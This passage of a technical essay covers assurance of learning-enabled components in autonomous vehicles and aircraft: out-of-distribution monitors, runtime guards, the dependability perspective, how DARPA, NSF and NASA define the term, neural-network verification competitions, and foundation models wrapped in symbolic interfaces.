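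They tested both on a simulated car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 meters away. A perception network estimates the distance from camera images, and a second LEC, trained by reinforcement learning, brakes to stop the car one to three meters short. The perception network learned from 8,160 images with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 out of 100. The rain changed only the images, not the road surface. On test images from the same rain range, the average error was 0.56 meters. In one episode with heavier rain, the error reached almost 11 meters and the car crashed.

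Across 200 episodes and several settings of each detector, the results were:

| | Autoencoder | SVDD |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 108 episodes with rain below 20 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| Misses in 92 episodes with rain above 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average delay before the alarm | 0.88–0.99 s | 0.60–1.04 s |
| Computing time per image | 19–75 ms | about 2 ms |

These results are strong for a difficult kind of input, but with only 92 episodes the true miss rate could still be about 3%. At its slowest setting, the autoencoder takes longer than the 50 milliseconds between images, so it could not keep up with the camera on the computer used in the tests.

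The delay matters more because a car still traveling at 90 km/h covers 15 to 26 meters in that time. Cai and Koutsoukos ended each simulation at the alarm, so the test does not show whether the car could then have stopped.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

Cai and Koutsoukos also tested the monitor on a self-driving network that an attacker could mislead by painting lines on the road. The monitor detected the attack in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in only 69. A guard that stopped the car at every alarm would have stopped it unnecessarily in the other 36.

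Lin, Dutta and colleagues base a general criticism on this in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025). They trained a network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings the motion differed greatly from the training data, but the pole stayed safely upright. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* describes the opposite problem, failures in which the system's dynamics change but the data show no distribution shift, and argues that monitors of this kind are poorly suited to detecting them.

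Lin and colleagues predict the safety margin itself. For the pole, this is the smallest distance from the permitted limits over the next 20 time steps, and a negative value means a violation. Their monitor puts a range around each prediction. The monitor widens later ranges after a miss, when the true margin falls outside the range, and narrows them after a success. Over a long run, the proportion of misses approaches a chosen rate, whatever the inputs. Because this guarantee applies only to the average, misses could still cluster in the few seconds before a crash.

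The method also assumes that the monitor receives error-free data on the map, the vehicle's state and any obstacles. Lin and colleagues make this assumption to separate safety monitoring from perception, which is sensible for research. But in the braking example, the LEC gets the distance to the obstacle wrong.

### Dependability and trustworthiness

The general argument for guards comes from Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), which distinguishes two perspectives. Under the trustworthiness perspective, developers seek assurance for the learned elements themselves through careful training, analysis, testing and restrictions. Under the dependability perspective, they base assurance only on parts that engineers understand almost completely, and trust the rest as little as possible. In the pure form of the dependability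 perspective, the assurance case does not rely on the LEC behaving well.

Engineers have long had to use bought-in software in critical systems, including software of uncertain pedigree, whose development they cannot vouch for. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the methods for containing such software are very similar to those they recommend for machine learning. A trained network poses in some ways the same problem, even when the engineers who install it also trained it.

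One argument against relying on tests of the learning-enabled component is statistical. A critical system on an airliner should fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. If a system runs for n hours without failure and engineers know nothing else about it, there is only about an even chance that it will run for another n hours without failure. Supporting the airliner target by testing alone would therefore take about a billion failure-free hours, or 115,000 years.

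Aircraft software can meet its reliability target because engineers know more about it than how long it has run without failure. If their study of the design has made them 95% confident that it contains no faults, n hours without failure support a prediction of about 10n more. Testing for 10,000 hours, which is feasible, is then enough to support the target of 100,000 hours for the first year of service, and experience in service can support later predictions. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that engineers cannot gain this prior confidence in a neural network, because training produces behavior that no one understands in detail. The error measurements and contracts may greatly improve the taxiing network and still leave it far from the airliner target.

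They do not dismiss such work. They see a spectrum between the two perspectives, where a real design may take partial credit for a well-tested LEC. A design that takes more credit needs more evidence about the LEC.

### When the guard has to see

Cofer himself raises the most serious objection in his 2020 slides, where he asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the LEC. If they cannot, the guard only moves the verification problem to another component.

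Bloomfield and Rushby's answer depends on what information the guard needs. They separate a system's model of its immediate surroundings from its model of how things behave, such as how quickly a car can brake. Engineers can usually write the model of behavior by hand, but the model of the surroundings is harder to build. For a drone that must stay inside a fixed volume of airspace, conventional navigation is enough, so engineers can assure the guard by conventional means. A self-driving car must recognize pedestrians, other vehicles and traffic signs, which usually requires machine learning.

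A guard that relies on the car's perception is subject to the same mistakes. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that checked the car's plans against the software's output would have lacked a correct prediction too.

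The guard could instead use something cruder, such as conventional radar and emergency braking, but forward collisions are only one hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which current emergency braking systems were not at all effective against sideways collisions at intersections. A crude guard may also brake hard for a harmless object.

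Diversity is one way to reduce this problem. The guard can have its own sensors, or perception software with a different design and training data. If each system fails once in 10,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. But scenes that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other. If the second system fails in one of every hundred cases where the first fails, the combined rate is one in a million, which is a hundred times worse. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to prove independence, so they claim only modest confidence from diversity.

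Protection can be layered, as in a nuclear power plant, where one system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down. Only the shutdown system has to meet the dependability target, while the second layer makes shutdowns rare. In a car, the middle layer could use machine learning. Suppose the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency backup would detect an unknown obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer that detected the obstruction earlier could change lanes instead. If the middle layer fails, the ride is rougher, but the safety claim is unaffected because it depends on the backup.

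This works only if the backup covers the hazards, so Bloomfield and Rushby also propose dividing operation into narrow sets of conditions they call micro-ODDs, each of which would have its own simple guard. An ODD, or "operational design domain", is the industry's term for the circumstances in which a system may operate. Forward radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic. On a highway, the guard could use cameras with conventional image processing to detect hazards further ahead, and reduce speed instead of braking hard.

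The car then needs a detector to recognize which conditions it is in, and a detection error would select the wrong guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task is simple enough that the detector might not need machine learning, or might use learning "of credible trustworthiness". A learned detector would require the same kind of evidence that the guards were meant to make unnecessary.

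## How the term spread, and disagreements over what it covers

Engineers have to decide what counts as an LEC before they can measure or guard one. The researchers who adopted DARPA's broad definition narrowed or widened it to suit their own problems.

### The term outside DARPA

The program's own tools kept the term LEC. The *Call for Papers* page on the public Assured Autonomy Tools Portal uses it in describing Vanderbilt's ALC tools. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, an undated DARPA presentation, mentions AI safety workshops and a competition in neural-network verification. The competition is probably VNN-COMP, which began in 2020 and whose organizers include Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt. The organizers write about neural networks rather than LECs, so the competition did little to spread DARPA's vocabulary.

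By October 2021, the term had a simpler meaning in *MoDALAS*, where Langford, Chan and colleagues at Michigan State University equated LECs with artificial intelligence and machine learning components, without mentioning background knowledge or unstructured environments. Their framework checks, while a vehicle operates, whether its LECs can be expected to meet its goals in the current conditions. In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) list a "learning enabled component" as one of three things a tester may examine, along with a traditional component and the whole system. They would judge the whole system by how its missions turn out, and the LEC by measures such as its robustness to a changed environment.

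NASA researchers brought the term into advice for the FAA and the aviation industry with *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024). They prefer "machine learnt component" and call it synonymous with LEC. The group included Ganesh Pai, who had earlier worked on the taxiing network, and Corina Păsăreanu and Divya Gopinath, who had earlier worked on contracts.

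DARPA itself used the term less consistently. In June 2022 it invited proposals for a program on systems that combine machine learning with symbolic reasoning (reasoning over explicit facts and rules). The technical description in the Information Innovation Office's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022) uses "ML components" and "hybrid AI components" instead of LEC, even where it summarizes Assured Autonomy.

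DARPA's aim changed along with the wording. According to the solicitation, monitoring and recovery keep a system safe, but the system may not accomplish its mission if brittle learning often triggers the fallback. DARPA therefore wanted to change the component's internals as well as contain it. Such a hybrid component would still fit the 2017 definition, because it acquires part of its knowledge by learning.

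The National Science Foundation (NSF) kept DARPA's term and widened it. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a $20 million call for proposals funded with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, requires applicants to discuss their "learning-enabled components" and explain why these suit the system. But it defines a learning-enabled system as any system with embedded machine learning components, and its examples include medicine, criminal justice and finance, so a program that scores loan applications could qualify. NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, whereas Neema had set out to guarantee safety in adversarial environments.

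### Must an LEC keep learning?

DARPA's phrase "acquired and updated" suggests a component that keeps learning while in use. Neema's example of automated brakes fits this reading because it includes a controller that learns the car's dynamics.

A component that keeps learning has a practical advantage. Suppose a car has learned that its brakes slow it by 8 meters per second squared. It needs about 39 meters to stop from 25 meters per second (v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration). If worn brakes reduce the deceleration to 6, it needs about 52 meters. A controller that keeps learning could detect the change and brake earlier, whereas a fixed one would still plan for 39 meters. NSF's Michael Littman described a similar aim to Federal News Network, which was software that remains safe "even as it continues to adapt to the data".

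In *Tools for Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Gabor Karsai, who led Vanderbilt's project, requires only that a learning-enabled component be built from data. His example is a network that learns to follow a lane from road images and a human driver's actions. Training such a network is easier than designing a complicated image-processing controller by hand, even if the network never changes afterward. The taxiing network is also fixed after training.

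Agogino and colleagues focus on "static" networks, whose parameters and structure do not change once they are in service. A developer could train such a network either by offline learning, in which the algorithm considers all the training examples at once, or by online learning, in which it takes them one after another, and then freeze the result.

A fixed network is much easier to verify because there is only one function to verify. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, write the problem as

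∀x: x ⊨ φ ⇒ N(x) ⊨ ψ

where N is the network, φ a condition on its input and ψ a condition on its output. The formula means that every input satisfying φ produces an output satisfying ψ. A verification tool tries to prove this or to find a counterexample.

One example is a network that recommends maneuvers for avoiding another aircraft. Here, φ describes situations where the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying toward this one, and ψ requires that the network never rate a strong left or strong right turn as the worst option. A proof covers every position and heading that φ allows, including untested ones.

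If the network changes its weights θ in flight, the proof covers only the old weights. Engineers could repeat it after every update, or they could try to prove the property for the whole set Θ of weights that learning might produce:

∀θ ∈ Θ, ∀x: x ⊨ φ ⇒ N_θ(x) ⊨ ψ

For the car's brakes, Θ might be a range of decelerations from 5 to 9. Engineers could write software that rejects any learned value outside the range, then prove that the controller is safe for every value inside it. For a perception network with two million weights, even describing a useful Θ is hard. Test results are limited too, since they describe only the network that the testers ran.

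A fixed model cannot respond to a change until someone replaces it. Agogino and colleagues allow developers to train a new static model on the data gathered during a period of service and install it in place of the old one. A fleet of aircraft could then learn from experience even though no aircraft learns in flight. This fits the word "updated" fairly well, but each new model needs fresh evidence. The ANSR solicitation points out that retraining is not guaranteed to remove a defect, and a new model could also make mistakes that the old one did not.

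NASA's narrower scope also leaves out reinforcement learning, one of the three kinds of learning that DARPA listed. Agogino and colleagues limit their advice to the kind of component they consider, without denying that components that use reinforcement learning exist.

The narrow meaning seems more useful for large perception networks at present, because it matches what engineers can collect evidence about. It fits poorly for adaptive controllers, which may have only a few learned parameters and are used because they adapt.

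### Where the component ends

VNN-COMP covers only the trained network. Each problem in the competition consists of a network, conditions on its inputs and outputs, and a time limit. Organizers can therefore compare tools fairly on networks from many fields without building a vehicle for each. Brix and colleagues report that the competition grew from five sets of problems in 2020 to twelve in 2022, with networks of up to 140 million parameters. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an event with standard file formats and equally priced hardware for all teams.

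Even this boundary is imprecise, because many verification tools model a network as exact mathematics, while computers round numbers. When an output is very close to the limit set by ψ, rounding can determine whether the property holds. In earlier years the organizers accepted counterexamples that broke the conditions by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both answers could count as correct.

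In 2026 the organizers required a counterexample's input to satisfy its conditions exactly, and they ran the network on that input with fixed software versions. If the output missed its conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but its answer could not be used to penalize a tool that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline results still depend on how a computer runs the network. A vehicle runs the network as a program that rounds numbers, so Agogino and colleagues ask for separate evidence about the trained model and about the executable version made from it.

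They also draw a wider boundary. Their machine learnt component contains one or more models, implemented in hardware or software, and the routines that prepare the input and process the output. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) includes much the same parts: a data pipeline, a trained model and, optionally, a step that converts the output into the form other software needs. It places monitoring in a separate component.

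Testing within the wider boundary can catch faults that a proof about the network would miss. Suppose the taxiing network learned from images with color channels in the order red, green, blue, but the aircraft's software supplies them as blue, green, red. Every proof about the network remains true, but the network's estimates may be useless. A test of the whole component would probably find this fault in the pipeline.

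Lewis and colleagues also have an organizational reason. The people who train a model often work in a different team or company from those who build the system, and they need to know which requirements they can test themselves. For example, they cannot test alone whether the component will disrupt other programs on the same computer, because that depends on the other programs.

To separate these cases, the researchers collected quality attributes from standards and earlier studies and sorted them into 80 groups. They judged that developers could test 44 of the groups on the component itself, but they also found that the surrounding system places requirements on the component for 40 of those 44. For example, a developer can measure a component's response time in isolation, but the design of the vehicle determines how fast the component must respond.

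They also asked 22 practitioners which properties they test, or should test, in machine learning models. Accuracy was the most common answer, at about 19% of responses, and most properties came up only once or twice. The survey is too small to describe the industry, but it supports their concern that developers may focus on predictions and neglect what the system needs.

The number of LECs in a vehicle depends on the choice of boundary. A perception unit with four networks is four LECs if each model counts, and possibly one under NASA's definition. Checking whether a team had met Neema's targets for the number of LECs in a system would therefore have required a counting rule.

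Karsai's lane follower extends the boundary much further, since one network takes in road images and outputs steering, acceleration and braking. Ellis and colleagues call this the end-to-end approach, as opposed to the modular one, in which perception feeds a separate planner. They confine their survey to modular designs partly because a person can tell what each module is responsible for, which bears on the evidence itself. Modular designs were also more common in government and industry vehicles when they wrote, though that may change.

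In the modular taxiing system, testers can compare the network's estimate of cross-track error with the true value. An end-to-end network would turn the same image directly into a steering command, so testers would have no estimate to check. They could compare its commands with a human pilot's, but two different commands may both be safe, and a command close to the pilot's may be dangerous at the wrong moment. They would mostly have to judge the network by where the aircraft goes, which makes faults harder to locate. Ellis and colleagues mention that researchers may be able to divide such a network into parts by studying its layers, which would recover some of the lost structure.

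### Foundation models as components

A foundation model is a large model that developers can put to many uses. Examples include language models and models that interpret images and text together. In a car, a single foundation model might describe the scene, predict what a pedestrian will do and propose a route.

NSF's call counts "foundational learning-based systems" as learning-enabled systems because others may later apply them in many fields. NSF also named generative AI when it announced $10.9 million for the program. DARPA started with a vehicle and looked at the learned parts inside it, whereas a general-purpose model exists before anyone has decided where it will be used. Until someone decides, it is hard to say what a safe output would be.

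Verification also becomes harder. An engineer can write φ and ψ much more easily for a network that chooses among a few maneuvers than for a model that may describe any street scene in words. Such models can also be far larger. The ANSR solicitation mentions some with hundreds of billions of parameters, at least 700 times as many as the largest network in the 2022 competition.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that the component idea can survive if engineers build explicit boundaries around the model. The 14 researchers, who include Taylor Johnson, published this agenda in October 2026. It is a proposal for research, not a report on a finished system. Applied to a car, it would work roughly as follows:

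1. The foundation model interprets the camera images.
2. An interface turns its output into a symbolic world model, an explicit record of objects, their positions and the relations between them.
3. Planning software uses this record to propose an action.
4. A guard checks the action and the conditions behind it, and if necessary modifies the action or switches to a verified backup.

If the model reports a pedestrian, Zheng and colleagues want the interface to carry the label along with the evidence for it, the time and place it applies to, its uncertainty, and the conditions under which the model is reliable. The model should also be able to return "unknown". Otherwise the planner may treat an uncertain result as certain.

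Each interface would also have a contract. Suppose a planner is proved safe as long as the reported distance to a pedestrian is wrong by no more than 3 meters. A foundation model whose error stays below 2 meters in daylight meets this condition in daylight. If developers replace it with a model whose error stays below 2.5 meters, the proof about the planner still applies, and they only need new evidence about the model. If the new model's error can reach 4 meters, the proof no longer applies. Zheng and colleagues hope that such contracts will let engineers update one part without certifying the whole vehicle again. They accept that many contracts will have to be probabilistic, and that writing a contract does not guarantee that the model satisfies it.

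Testers can also use the explicit record to count the situations their tests have covered, such as a cyclist overtaking a parked bus, instead of the pixels or neurons the tests have varied. Foundation models could help write these tests, along with specifications and monitors, provided that independent software checks the results.

The agenda describes several obstacles. One is specifying what the vehicle should do. The meaning of "maintain a safe distance," for example, depends on speed, weather and the kind of road, and engineers have to write all of this down before a tool can check it. Another is combining a proof about the planner with test results for the model and records from the road. These support different kinds of claim, and Zheng and colleagues oppose reducing them to one confidence score. Certification is also difficult because the model, the roads and the data may all change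 after approval.

The most serious difficulty is that the symbolic record may be wrong. If the model leaves a pedestrian out of it, the planner may treat the road as empty without making any logical error, and a monitor that reads the same record will miss the pedestrian too. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap between the symbols and the physical world, and expect testing to remain necessary where no one can prove that the two agree.

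Zheng and colleagues cite two early examples of parts of the design, both developed partly by members of their own group. NeuroSymLand (2026) helps a drone choose a landing site by turning what its perception networks detect into an explicit scene description, which a logical reasoner checks for safety. RusTReach (2025) combines a learned navigation policy with runtime calculations of where the vehicle could go next. As the agenda describes them, neither tests the complete design with a large general-purpose model controlling a vehicle. They name VNN-COMP as a starting point for evaluating such systems, but say that extending existing competitions to contracts and symbolic interfaces is still a research objective.

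The proposal also depends on engineers keeping the model behind an interface. Some newer models, called vision-language-action models, turn images and instructions into actions. If such a model drives the car directly, it may not produce a symbolic record of the scene before it acts. A monitor could still reject a dangerous action, but engineers would have no record to check for whether the model had detected the pedestrian.
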